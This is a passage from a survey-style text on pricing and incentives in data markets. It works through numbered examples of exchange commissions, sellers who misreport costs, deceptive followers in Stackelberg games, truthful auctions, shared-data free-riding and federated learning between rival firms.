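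Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal pricing approaches for data markets in market-operated data exchanges*, put the marketplace itself first. One of them, Xiaochen Zuo, works at the Shanghai Data Exchange. They argue that exchanges cannot rely on government support forever and need a way to make a profit. In their game, the exchange sets a commission rate τ on sales, suppliers set prices per unit of data, and a buyer then chooses a supplier and a quantity y. The payoffs from a purchase are

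buyer: A ln(1 + y) − py

supplier: (1 − τ)py − cy

exchange: τpy − operating cost

Here c is the supplier's cost per unit. The buyer purchases until the next unit is worth no more than its price, at y = A/p − 1. In the first version of the game, each supplier ignores its rivals. Substituting the buyer's response into the supplier's profit gives a best price of

p = √(Ac/(1 − τ))

The exchange then earns τ(A − p), less its operating cost. A higher commission brings it a larger share of each sale but also raises prices and reduces sales. When suppliers have equal costs, the best rate satisfies

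√(A/c) = (1 − τ/2)/(1 − τ)^1.5

With A = 45 and c = 10, the best commission is 50%. The operating cost is fixed, so it does not affect the rate. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their fees come out high and attribute this to omitting exchanges' investment in developing the market. They also allow for a legal limit on the rate.

In the second version, suppliers compete, and each one's chance of a sale is inversely proportional to its price. The table compares both versions with a market that has no commission, using ten identical suppliers for the competitive case. The last row gives the total gain as a share of the gain possible if data sold at cost.

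| | No commission, no competition | Commission, no competition | Commission and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission rate | 0 | 50% | 48.5% |
| Price | 21.2 | 30 | 27.3 |
| Quantity | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Exchange's revenue | 0 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Supplier's profit | 12.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Buyer's payoff | 10.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Share of possible gain | 69% | 41% | 49% |

Competition helps all three parties, as Lyu and colleagues also find. Suppliers still keep a large markup in the second version, which Lyu and colleagues call perfectly competitive. At a commission of 50%, a supplier breaks even at a price of 20, but the price would fall only to 27.7 even with an unlimited number of suppliers. If the buyer chose the supplier that gave it the highest payoff, as Lyu and colleagues assume elsewhere in the model, identical suppliers would undercut one another until the price reached 20.

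The exchange could do better than either version by charging a fixed fee. In the first column, a fee of 10 per purchase would leave the supplier with 2.6, the buyer with 10.1 and the exchange with 10. Each would earn more than with a 50% commission and no competition. The exchange would need to know the supplier's costs to set such a fee, as with the lump sum in the first example.

In their simulations, Lyu and colleagues drew costs for ten suppliers from a normal distribution with a mean of 10, repeated this 1,000 times, and varied A from 20 to 45. They did not fit the model to any transactions, so the results show what the formulas imply, but not what commission a real exchange should charge.

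The model also has no variable for quality. At a 50% commission, a supplier that cut its cost from 10 to 1 by selling worthless data would raise its profit from 2.5 to 14 if the buyer could not tell the difference. It would also charge less than honest suppliers, so price competition would bring it more customers.

### Who keeps the surplus

The exchange moves first and takes 57% of the gain when suppliers don't compete, close to the 64% the buyer keeps in Share. Bo and Chang's market maker also moves first, but with a quadratic price it always earns less than the buyer. In the example, it keeps 3 of a gain of 8, and the people the data describes only break even because their compensation matches their loss of privacy. The market maker's disadvantage comes from the shape of the price rule, since it keeps 6.33 at g = 1.2. The simulation in *Dynamic Data Pricing* produces no surplus to divide.

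Further down the chain, moving earlier does not always bring a larger share either. The exchange's suppliers set their prices before the buyer chooses, yet they get 19% of the gain and the buyer gets 24%. *Equilibrium in the Canonical Stackelberg Triopoly via Response Functions* (2026) cites a similar result from 1992 for firms that choose their output one after another, where the first mover's advantage in a two-firm market need not extend to every position in a longer sequence.

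## Sellers who misreport their costs

The buyer in Bi and colleagues' market sets its price using the sum of 1/λ over all sellers, where λ is a seller's sensitivity to privacy loss. In practice, each seller would have to report its own λ. If a seller overstates it, data look scarcer than they are, and the buyer pays more per unit.

### A false report in the four-seller market

In the earlier example, all four sellers have λ = 0.5, the data price is 0.0915 and each seller earns 0.00419. If one seller claims λ = 1, the sum of 1/λ falls from 8 to 7 and the data price rises to 0.0940. The seller's profit from lying depends on the quality it then delivers. At the new price, the best quality for the seller, given its true λ, is 0.094, but a seller that really had λ = 1 would deliver only 0.047.

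| Reports | Delivery | Data price | Total quality | Profit of each liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | As reported | 0.0915 | 0.366 | – |
| One claims λ = 1 | Free | 0.0940 | 0.376 | 0.00442 |
| One claims λ = 1 | As reported | 0.0940 | 0.329 | 0.0033 |
| All claim λ = 1 | Free | 0.1036 | 0.414 | 0.00536 |
| All claim λ = 1 | As reported | 0.1036 | 0.207 | 0.0040 |

A seller that can deliver freely gains from any exaggeration of its costs, and it gains more the more it exaggerates. As its claimed λ grows without limit, its profit approaches 0.0047. The three honest sellers also benefit from the higher price.

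If the seller must deliver what its report implies, claiming λ = 1 lowers its profit by a fifth, because it sells half as much for a price only 3% higher. A small lie can still raise profit. The best claim, about 0.53, raises it by 0.3%, while any claim above about 0.56 earns less than an honest report. Sellers can gain more by coordinating. If all four claimed 0.67 and delivered accordingly, they would restrict supply together as a cartel does, and each would earn 0.0044.

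To tie a seller's delivery to its reported cost, the broker would have to refuse the extra 0.047 units that the misreporting seller offers. But the broker earns a margin of 0.094 on every unit it resells, and the buyer values another unit at about twice what it pays. Both would rather accept the extra data, so the threat to refuse it works only if the broker can commit to it.

When all four sellers falsely claim λ = 1 and deliver freely, the broker's profit before manufacturing costs rises from 0.033 to 0.043, while the buyer's payoff falls only from 0.0890 to 0.0875. Total welfare rises from 0.139 to 0.152 because the false reports undo part of the double markdown.

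### Followers who imitate another type

Economists call a follower's private payoffs its type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies followers who behave as if they were a different type so that the leader learns the wrong payoffs. In the paper's example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher chooses one to attack. The poacher is equally likely to be type A, who values area 1 highly, or type B, who values both areas equally.

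Against a poacher known to be type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 0.5 and the poacher 0. Against a known type B, the ranger splits the time equally and gets 0. A type-A poacher who always acts like type B therefore faces the equal split, attacks area 1 and earns 1, while the ranger gets 0 from both types.

The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 just over half the time when a poacher appears to be type B. A real type B then attacks area 2, and anyone imitating type B must do the same. A type-A poacher would get −1/3 from that attack, so he stops pretending. The ranger loses a little against type B but earns about 0.25 on average instead of 0.

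In the general model, the leader knows the possible types and how likely each is. It commits to a menu that lists, for each type, a leader strategy and the response expected from that type. The follower picks the entry that gives it the highest true payoff, and must then respond as the type it claims to be. A menu is incentive compatible, meaning that nobody gains by lying, if for every pair of types θ (theta) and β

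payoff of type θ from the entry for θ ≥ payoff of type θ from the entry for β

Gan and colleagues prove that such a menu always exists, and that the best one gives the leader at least as much as the best single strategy used against all types. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm for finding the best menu can guarantee substantially more than 1/k of the best payoff when there are k types. This holds with or without the truth-telling condition, and even if followers have only three actions. The problem becomes easy if the number of types is fixed, or if the leader demands truthful reports and may choose at random among several outcomes for each report.

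In simulations with randomly generated payoffs, a leader who believed deceitful followers usually earned almost as much as one facing honest followers. Gan and colleagues suggest that lies that happened to help the leader offset the harmful ones. The leader's losses grew with the number of follower types.

Requiring the follower to keep acting as its claimed type corresponds to the case in the four-seller market where sellers deliver as reported. Gan and colleagues leave for future work the case where the follower returns to its true best response once the leader has finished learning. That corresponds to free delivery, where the sellers gained most.

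### How much a learning leader can lose

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower act as if it had any payoffs it chooses. The leader knows its own payoffs, infers the follower's from the follower's behaviour, and commits to the strategy that seems best. The leader never suspects a lie, and the follower never stops acting on the false payoffs. Both players have finitely many actions, though the leader may randomise.

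Let M be the most that the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can lead the leader to a strategy x, with response j, if and only if

leader's payoff at (x, j) ≥ M

The follower does this by pretending to prefer responses that hurt the leader whenever the leader tries something better for itself. Birmpas and colleagues show how to construct false payoffs that make all these responses look rational, so the leader cannot detect the lie by checking whether they are consistent. The calculation takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the game grows.

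The false game may have several equilibria, and the leader might pick one that the follower doesn't want. A second theorem shows that if the leader has a single best action against each of the follower's actions, the follower can ensure that the false game has only one equilibrium, with a payoff to the follower arbitrarily close to its best possible payoff.

The one-consumer, one-producer game has infinitely many prices and qualities, so these theorems do not apply to it directly, but the same kind of lie works. With quality worth 4 per unit and λ = 1, the producer would gain nothing by misreporting λ, because the consumer pays 2 per unit whatever λ is. But suppose the producer falsely claims that it must first spend 3.8 on equipment. The lowest price that would cover this is about 3.90, at which the producer supplies a quality of 1.95. The consumer accepts because any lower price would leave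 it with nothing. Its payoff falls from 2 to 0.20, while the producer's rises from 1 to 3.8.

The consumer's guaranteed payoff M is zero here because the producer can always supply nothing. Checking delivery would not expose the lie, because a producer that really had the reported equipment cost would supply the same quality at that price. The consumer would need to inspect the equipment or find another producer.

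### Estimating costs from test prices

A platform can try to infer costs from behaviour instead of asking for them. Sedghani, Ardagna and colleagues, in *An Incentive Mechanism based on a Stackelberg Game for Mobile Crowdsensing Systems*, do this for phone users. A user who senses for t hours has a cost of at²/2 + bt + c. At an hourly price p, the user's best choice is

t = (p − b)/a

provided this is positive and within the user's time limit. The platform finds the limit by offering a very high price. It then sends two test prices, p′ and p″, and receives two replies, t′ and t″, from which it calculates

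a = (p″ − p′)/(t″ − t′)

b = p′ − at′

For example, a user with a = 1.5 and b = 0.75 offers 1.5 hours at a price of 3 and 1.7 hours at 3.3. The platform recovers a = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and b = 3 − 2.25 = 0.75.

In simulations, this method needed 53 to 80 times fewer messages and 23 to 650 times less computing time than an earlier one in which the platform and users negotiate over many rounds. It is sensitive to rounding because its two test prices are very close together. At prices of 3 and 3.01, the same user would offer 1.5 and 1.507 hours. If the user rounded 1.507 to 1.51, the platform would calculate a = 1 and b = 1.5.

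Sedghani and colleagues assume that users reply truthfully to the test prices, even though the users want to keep their costs private. But a user can hide a cost by replying as a user with different costs would, just as a rich peer could hide its credits in Kang and Wu's network. If the user in the example offers 1 and 1.2 hours, the platform concludes that b is 1.5. If each hour is worth 5 to the platform, its best price for this user is (5 + b)/2. The lie then raises the price from 2.875 to 3.25 and the user's profit, before the fixed cost c, from 1.51 to 2.08. If the user had to work the hours implied by the false replies, the profit would still rise, to 1.90.

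The platform could reduce the gain from lying by having users work the hours they offer during the tests. The user would then lose 0.19 in each of the two tests by working too little, or 0.38 in total. But the user gains at least 0.39 from the lie on every later task, so one such task makes up for the loss.

### Patient followers

Whether a lie of this kind benefits the follower depends on how much the follower cares about later deals. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) presents learning methods for leaders whose followers may accept a loss now to mislead them. These methods treat a follower's choices as approximately optimal and tolerate the errors. They work if the follower values future payoffs less than the leader does, which limits how much the follower will sacrifice to deceive the leader.

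*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) treats the opposite case, in which the follower is more patient. It also drops the assumption that the follower knows the leader's payoffs from the start. The follower explores until it has learned the best manipulation and then exploits the leader. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a leader whose learning method may switch between equally good actions. The follower then chooses the manipulation that gives it the highest payoff if the leader picks the action worst for the follower.

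Economists have long known that a leader may gain nothing by learning in simple pricing problems. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this the No Learning Theorem. If a seller repeatedly offers an item to one patient buyer with a fixed private value, no policy of changing prices earns more than the best constant price. The buyer refuses some good offers to make its value look low, which cancels what the seller could gain from learning. By symmetry, the same applies when a data buyer faces one patient seller with a fixed private cost, if the seller can only accept or refuse offers for a fixed data set.

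Albert and colleagues also prove that in games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic. They prove that pricing is an exception. Data markets are closer to pricing than to these random games, since every price increase moves money directly from one side to the other.

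These results assume that the leader can commit to how it will use what it learns. Without that commitment, followers face the ratchet effect, in which good performance leads to tougher terms later. In the four-seller market, a seller that claims λ = 1 but delivers 0.094 reveals its true cost. If the buyer can use that information to lower its next price, the seller has a reason to deliver less now.

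A leader can also mislead followers who learn. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the leader rewards one action until the follower's estimate of its value is high, then switches to a strategy that makes another action better for the follower. A data platform could do this by paying well for one kind of data until sellers rely on the income. The paper does not claim that this deception is profitable in every game.

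### Menus that draw out the truth

With a menu of contracts, the consumer doesn't need to estimate costs, because each producer reveals its cost by the contract it chooses. Suppose the consumer in the two-player game doesn't know whether the producer has λ = 1 or λ = 2, and considers both equally likely. If the consumer knew λ, it would pay a low-cost producer 4 for a quality of 2 and a high-cost producer 2 for a quality of 1, just covering their costs. But if it offers both contracts, a low-cost producer chooses the one for a quality of 1, because providing that quality costs it only 1 and leaves a profit of 1.

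To make the low-cost producer choose the larger contract, the consumer must let it earn at least as much there. It can raise the payment from 4 to 5. It can also make the smaller contract less attractive by asking for a lower quality. If the high-cost contract specifies a quality of q and pays 2q², a low-cost producer could take it and earn 2q² − q² = q². The payment for a quality of 2 must therefore be 4 + q². The consumer's expected payoff is

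½ × (8 − 4 − q²) + ½ × (4q − 2q²)

which is highest at q = 2/3.

| Offer | Low-cost producer supplies | High-cost producer supplies | Consumer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 2 for 4 | 1 for 2 | 3 |
| Same two contracts, costs unknown | 1 for 2 | 1 for 2 | 2 |
| Higher payment for the truth | 2 for 5 | 1 for 2 | 2.5 |
| Best menu | 2 for 4.44 | 0.67 for 0.89 | 2.67 |
| Single price of 2 per unit | 1 for 2 | 0.5 for 1 | 1.5 |

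With the best menu, the low-cost producer receives 0.44 more than its cost, and the high-cost producer supplies a third less than the efficient quality. The consumer accepts this inefficiency because it reduces the payment needed to get truthful cost reports. If nine producers in ten had low costs, the consumer would ask the high-cost ones for a quality of only 0.18.

The single price per unit does worst, even though it needs no reports. But a menu requires more information than a price, because the consumer must know which costs are possible and how likely they are. The best menu is easy to calculate here because there are two types of producer and the low-cost one can supply any quality more cheaply. Gan and colleagues' hardness results concern games without such a simple ordering of types.

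### An auction that rewards honest bids

In the phone-sensing auction that Yang and colleagues propose, the platform does not need to know how likely different costs are. The platform lists tasks and the value of each. Each user names a set of tasks and a bid, the lowest payment the user claims to need for doing all of them.

If winners received what they bid, they would have a reason to overstate their costs. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user with a cost of 3 can bid 4.5, still win and receive 4.5. Their truthful auction relies on a result by the economist Roger Myerson, who showed that honest bidding is always optimal if two conditions hold: lowering a bid never turns a winner into a loser, and each winner receives the highest amount they could have bid and still won.

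To select winners, the platform calculates how much value each user would add to the tasks already covered and subtracts the user's bid. It picks the user with the largest difference and repeats this until no remaining user would add more value than their bid.

In Yang and colleagues' main example, six tasks have values A = 3, B = 8, C = 6, D = 8, E = 10 and F = 9.

| User | Tasks | Total value | Bid | Payment |
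|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D, E | 27 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | B, C, E | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | C, D, F | 23 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | C | 6 | 5 | 0 |

User 1 wins first, with a difference of 19. User 3 would then add only task F, for a difference of 9 − 6 = 3, and user 2 would add only task B, for a difference of 8 − 6 = 2, so user 3 wins next, followed by user 2. User 4 would add nothing and loses.

To find user 3's payment, the platform reruns the selection without user 3, picking user 1 and then user 2. User 3 could have taken user 1's place by bidding up to 23 − 19 = 4, or user 2's place by bidding up to 9 − 2 = 7. After both had won, user 3 would still have added task F and could have bid up to 9. The payment is the highest of these three amounts, 9. User 3's bid does not affect it, so raising the bid from 6 to 8 leaves the payment at 9, while a bid of 10 loses the auction.

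The three winners bid 20 in total and receive 26 for tasks worth 44, so the platform keeps 18. If it knew everyone's costs, it could hire only users 2 and 3, pay them 12 for tasks worth 41 and keep 29. Of the 11 it loses, 6 is what it pays above the winners' costs to get honest bids, and 5 comes from the selection rule. User 1 looks best at the start but adds only task A, worth 3, once the other two have been hired. Yang and colleagues accept such losses because finding the best set of users is too hard to compute in large auctions. In their simulations, the truthful auction brought the platform more than an auction that pays winners their bids when there were 100 tasks, but less when there were many.

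Competition reduces the additional payments. If a fifth user offered the same tasks as user 3 for 6.5, user 3 would receive 6.5 instead of 9.

The auction gives users a reason to be honest about their costs, but not about their data. If user 3 could invent the readings at a cost of 0.1, an honest bid of 0.1 would still win and bring a payment of 9, raising the user's profit from 3 to 8.9.

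## Several buyers paying the same data sources

A menu or an auction can get producers to report their costs honestly, but both are designed for a single paying consumer. When several consumers use the same data, each can free-ride by leaving the others to pay for quality.

### Two buyers and one source

As an illustration, suppose two buyers each value a source's data at 6 per unit of quality, and quality q costs the source q². The buyers announce prices p₁ and p₂ at the same time, and the source then chooses one quality for both, because copying the data costs nothing. The source earns (p₁ + p₂)q − q², so it responds to the sum of the prices:

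q = (p₁ + p₂)/2

The first buyer's payoff is therefore (6 − p₁)(p₁ + p₂)/2, which is highest at

p₁ = (6 − p₂)/2

Whenever one buyer raises its price by 1, the other lowers its own by a half. The two best responses meet where each buyer pays 2, which gives a quality of 2. A joint buyer with a value of 12 per unit would pay 6 and obtain 3, and the efficient quality is 6. Adding more buyers of the same kind widens the gap:

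| Buyers | Price each pays | Quality | Quality if they bought jointly | Efficient quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.73 | 15 | 30 |

Quality never exceeds 3, however many buyers there are. The equilibrium is unique, but a large group may have trouble reaching it. If all buyers re-optimise simultaneously, a small deviation from equilibrium shared by all of them halves each round with two buyers, stays the same size with three and grows with four.

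If the second buyer's value falls from 6 to 3, that buyer pays nothing. The first buyer pays 3, quality is 1.5, and the second buyer still benefits from the data. Both earn 4.5, although the second values the data half as much as the first.

*Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues, 2019) finds the same pattern in a model of a private firm that sells population statistics. The firm compensates people for their loss of privacy and provides only as much accuracy as the consumer who values it most will pay for. The other consumers use the published statistics for free, and accuracy is inefficiently low.

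### Paying for hidden effort

The illustration assumes that buyers can measure quality, but *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, by Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, studies buyers who can't. Each buyer wants to estimate an unknown function, such as how pollution varies across a city, and each source measures the function at one fixed point. The reading equals the true value plus random noise, whose variance σ² falls as the source's effort e rises. Everyone knows how variance depends on effort, but only the source knows how much effort it made.

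The payment contract comes from Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, who considered a single buyer. The buyer predicts each source's reading from all the other sources' readings and pays

c − a × (reading − prediction)²

On average, the squared difference equals the variance of the reading plus the variance of the prediction's error. The source controls only the variance of its reading, so it chooses the effort e that minimizes aσ² + e, whatever the other sources do. The buyer can set the incentive a to get any effort it wants, then set the fixed part c so that the expected payment just covers that effort. The equilibrium among the sources is unique, and the buyer does as well as if it could choose their effort directly.

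Suppose ten sources measure the same quantity, the buyer averages their readings, and σ² = exp(−2e). If each unit of squared error in the average costs the buyer 5,000, each unit of variance in one reading costs it 50. The buyer sets a = 50, and each source responds with an effort of 2.30, which gives a variance of 0.01. The fixed part of the payment is 2.86, and the source expects to lose 0.56 of it through the penalty.

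If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 2% of honest readings would, by chance, differ so much from the prediction that the source would owe the buyer money. The contract also depends on sources being unable to invent readings. If all ten sources agreed on a number and reported it, every difference would be zero and each would collect 2.86 for no effort.

### What changes with a second buyer

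Westenbroek and colleagues model several buyers offering such contracts to the same sources at once. A source responds to the sum of the buyers' incentives and gives them all the same reading. The combined payments to each source must cover its effort, and no buyer's expected payment may be negative. One buyer's contract therefore limits which contracts the others can offer. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that accounts for such limits.

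In the averaging example with N sources and M identical buyers, their general condition reduces to

a = g + a × (M − 1)/(N − 1)

where g is the buyer's own benefit from a unit less variance in one reading. The second term comes from an attempt to make other buyers pay. If buyer A gets one source to work harder, buyer B's predictions of the other sources' readings improve. B then deducts less from those sources' pay, so A can pay them less. B has the same incentive, and the two push effort above the efficient level.

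Solving the equation shows that total incentives are (N − 1)/(N − M) times the efficient ones. In the table, the number of sources is fixed at ten and the buyers' combined cost of error at 5,000. Total cost is the buyers' losses from error plus the sources' effort.

| Buyers | Incentive relative to efficient | Effort per source | Excess total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 2.36 | 0.1% |
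| 5 | 1.8 | 2.60 | 2.6% |
| 9 | 9 | 3.40 | 23% |
| 10 or more | No equilibrium | – | – |

With ten or more buyers, each always wants to raise its incentives further in response to the others. In the general model, a matrix records how strongly each buyer's incentives push up those of the others, and its spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) determines whether this process settles. Westenbroek and colleagues assume that every buyer benefits from better data from every source, and that together they value the data enough to make the sources work. The possible outcomes are then as follows:

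- With one buyer, the equilibrium is unique and efficient.
- With several buyers sharing sources and no limit on effort, there are infinitely many equilibria if the spectral radius is below 1 and none otherwise. All the equilibria involve the same effort and differ only in who pays for it.
- With several buyers and an upper limit on each source's effort, there are always infinitely many equilibria, and effort may differ between them.
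- If each source serves only one buyer, the equilibrium is unique.

An upper limit guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is a good one. For example, when two buyers average the readings of two sources, both sources work at full capacity no matter how little the buyers value accuracy.

Effort in a shared market is efficient only if no source's data help to predict another's. Westenbroek and colleagues show that this condition never holds when buyers use linear regression. They give no general limit on the excess cost, because that cost depends on the estimation method and on how effort reduces noise. An earlier version, *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2017), gives an example with two buyers and two sources. It reports that the ratio of actual to lowest possible cost grows without limit as the sources'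 positions converge, but its formulas give a limit of 2, because effort rises only with the logarithm of the incentive. The example also requires a buyer to fit a straight line to a single reading, which the contract of Cai and colleagues rules out.

The contracts themselves must cause the excess effort, because it remains when the buyers do not compete, as in the averaging example. The 2017 version instead attributes it to buyers ignoring the harm that their better estimates do to competitors.

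### Why nobody can say who pays

Buyers who pay a simple price per unit get too little quality, while buyers who use these contracts get too much effort. The fixed part of the payment accounts for much of the difference. Suppose the two buyers in the first example can each add a fixed amount to their price, and the source participates only if the total covers its cost, q². The first buyer then has to pay whatever part of q² the second does not, so its payoff is

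6q − (q² − p₂q − c₂)

This is highest when q = (6 + p₂)/2, which the first buyer can achieve by setting p₁ = 6. The second buyer also sets a price of 6, so quality reaches the efficient level of 6. The fixed amounts are negative and bring the total payment down to the source's cost of 36.

Nothing determines how the buyers divide the payment of 36. Each may pay 18 and earn 18, or one may pay it all and earn nothing while the other earns 36. A buyer who pays the larger share cannot reduce it alone, because the source would then refuse to supply the data. Free-riding no longer lowers quality in this example, but one buyer can still use data that another pays for.

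Wadhwa and Dong (2020), in *Equilibrium Selection in Data Markets*, prove that a broad class of contracts combining a fixed part with a part that depends on the data has infinitely many equilibria. Two standard methods for choosing among equilibria, variational and normalised equilibrium, also leave many candidates. Wadhwa and Dong conclude that changing the contracts is unlikely to produce a unique outcome. In the two-buyer example, a price per unit with no fixed part produces a unique outcome, but quality is then only a third of the efficient level.

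### Three remedies in the two-buyer example

| Arrangement | Quality | Buyers' combined payoff | Source's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices, shared data | 2 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Joint purchasing at one price | 3 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Exclusive contract with one buyer | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Access only for those who pay, source sets the price | 6 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

### Joint purchasing

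Joint purchasing makes everyone better off and gives every member access to data that cost nothing to copy. Quality still reaches only half the efficient level because of the markdown. The group could again avoid the markdown by paying a lump sum if it knew the source's cost.

The group must also keep its members. If four such buyers buy jointly at one price, quality is 6 and each earns 18. If one leaves but can still get the data, quality falls to 4.5 and the leaver earns 27. The other three earn 13.5 each, more than the 11.5 they would earn if all four bought separately, so they have no reason to punish the leaver by disbanding.

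Free-riding can also return inside the group if a buyer underreports its value. Suppose the two buyers divide the bill in proportion to the values they report. If one reports 3 instead of its true value of 6, the group pays 4.5 per unit instead of 6, and that buyer pays a third of the bill. Its payoff rises from 9 to 10.1, while the honest buyer's falls to 6.75.

Members with different needs may also struggle to buy together. *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (2025) describes a group in which only a few members need a certain category of data and a single seller controls it. If those members cannot afford the seller's price, the joint purchase may fail, and the other members may also lose data they wanted.

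### Exclusive contracts

Under exclusive contracts, each source has only one buyer, so there is no dispute over who pays. Westenbroek and colleagues show that the outcome is then efficient for a given assignment of sources to buyers, provided the buyers do not also compete in a product market. This measure of efficiency excludes what the data would have been worth to everyone else.

In the two-buyer example, that omission outweighs the benefit of exclusivity. Even if the source and its only buyer agreed on the quality that was best for the two of them, their total gain would be 9, compared with 20 when both buyers use the data and each tries to free-ride.

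The averaging example gives a similar result. If two buyers share all ten sources, the total cost is 28.06, only 0.03 (0.1%) above the minimum. Giving each buyer five sources to itself removes this inefficiency but raises the total cost by 12%, to 31.49. Each source works harder, but each average contains only half as many readings. Exclusivity is more useful where sharing leads to extreme overwork or leaves no equilibrium.

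### Access only for those who pay

The source can instead share its data with every buyer that pays and refuse the rest. Online marketplaces already sell data this way. Snowflake Marketplace lets providers charge for each query or each row, according to *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026). If the source in the two-buyer example moves first and knows both values, it can charge each buyer 6 per unit of quality. It then earns 12 per unit and supplies the efficient 6 units. The buyers pay the full value of the data, so they would prefer even the equilibrium in which they free-ride on each other.

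If the buyers' values differ, a single price may exclude one of them. Suppose the second buyer's value is 2.9. At a price of 2.9, both buyers buy and the source earns a profit of 8.4. At a price of 6, only the first buys, but the source earns 9, so it chooses the higher price and supplies a quality of 3. Giving the second buyer a copy would create another 8.7 of value at no extra cost, but if the source gave away copies, the first buyer would want one too. The source could charge each buyer a different price, but it would have to know their values and prevent them from sharing copies.

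Setting prices to balance supply and demand may not solve the problem either. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (2026) gives an example with non-rival data in which the only market-clearing outcome brings in far less than the maximum possible revenue. For ordinary goods, market-clearing prices do maximise revenue under standard assumptions about buyers. For data, they could keep access affordable for more buyers but leave sources too little revenue to pay for better quality.

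## Rival firms and a data seller that cannot commit

The buyers in the two-buyer example free-ride on each other's payments, but neither is worse off when the other gets the data. Firms that sell competing products do lose out, because a rival that trains on the same data improves its product and takes customers away. A firm will therefore pay less for data that its rivals also have, and it may refuse to share its own data even if sharing costs nothing.

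### Two firms and one shared model

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, model two firms that could use federated learning to improve their products. They give electric cars as an example, where driving and charging data improve the software. The game has four steps:

- Each firm decides whether to join. If either refuses, both train on their own data alone.
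- If both join, each chooses how much data to contribute.
- Both firms set their prices at the same time.
- Consumers choose how much of each product to buy.

Write V₁ and V₂ for the quality of the two products after training, and q₁ and q₂ for the amounts sold. Firm 1 can sell q₁ at a price of

p₁ = V₁ − q₁ − γq₂

and the same holds for firm 2 with the numbers exchanged. The parameter γ (gamma) measures competition. At 0 the products do not compete at all, and at 1 they are perfect substitutes. Quality is the product's initial quality plus f(data), where f rises with the amount of data used but by less and less. Production costs nothing, so firm 1's payoff is p₁q₁.

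Backward induction starts with the prices. In equilibrium,

p₁ = ((2 − γ²)V₁ − γV₂)/(4 − γ²)

firm 1's profit = p₁²/(1 − γ²)

A firm's profit rises with its own quality and falls with its rival's. If sharing improves firm 1's product by g₁ and firm 2's by g₂, firm 1 gains from sharing only if

(2 − γ²)g₁ > γg₂

The firm with less data always gains, because it receives the larger improvement. Whether the firms share therefore depends on the firm with more data. Initial quality does not appear in the condition for sharing, so a strong brand does not affect a firm's willingness to share.

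In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, firm 1 has 30 units of data and an initial quality of 20, firm 2 has 10 units and an initial quality of 15, and f is the square root. Sharing raises firm 1's quality from 25.5 to 26.3 and firm 2's from 18.2 to 21.3. Firm 2 gains 3.7 times as much, and firm 1 agrees to share only if γ is below 0.475. Firm 1 would be more willing to share if the information gap were smaller. At γ = 0.6, for example, it would share if firm 2 had more than 13 units of data.

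### Whether a firm withholds data

Firm 2, which Meng and colleagues call a free-rider, free-rides only in the sense that it has less data to contribute. They prove that once both firms have joined, each contributes all its data. Another unit of data improves both products equally, and equal improvements raise each firm's profit as long as γ is below 1.

This result depends on the quality formula's assumption that a firm cannot use the data it withholds. In practice, a firm could take the shared model and train it further on its private data. Its own quality would then be the same whatever it contributed, and contributing would only help its rival. At γ = 0.3, if firm 1 contributed everything and firm 2 nothing, firm 2 would earn 78.7 instead of 77.5. Firm 1 would earn 128.4, less than the 134.2 it earns by training alone, so it would not join. If both firms could withhold data in this way,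 neither would contribute anything.

### When a subsidy restores sharing

Firm 2 can offer to pay firm 1 to join. The table shows the results of Meng and colleagues' formulas for their example at three levels of competition.

| γ | Firm 1's profit, alone → sharing | Firm 2's profit, alone → sharing | Consumers' gain from sharing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 134.2 → 138.4 | 52.6 → 77.5 | 22.4 | Both share |
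| 0.6 | 112.5 → 108.8 | 24.8 → 43.4 | 26.5 | Sharing needs a subsidy |
| 0.85 | 98.2 → 80.6 | 0.8 → 7.9 | 31.6 | No subsidy is enough |

At γ = 0.3 no subsidy is needed. At γ = 0.6 firm 1 loses 3.7 and firm 2 gains 18.6, so any payment from firm 2 to firm 1 between those amounts leaves both better off. At γ = 0.85 firm 1 loses 17.6, more than twice what firm 2 gains. In this example, a subsidy restores sharing when γ is between 0.475 and about 0.78.

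A subsidy fails under strong competition because sharing narrows firm 1's lead in quality from 7.3 to 5.0. When consumers see the products as nearly interchangeable, most of the firms' combined profit comes from that lead. At γ = 0.85, firm 1 has to cut its price from 5.2 to 4.7 even though its product has improved. Most of what firm 1 loses goes to consumers rather than to firm 2.

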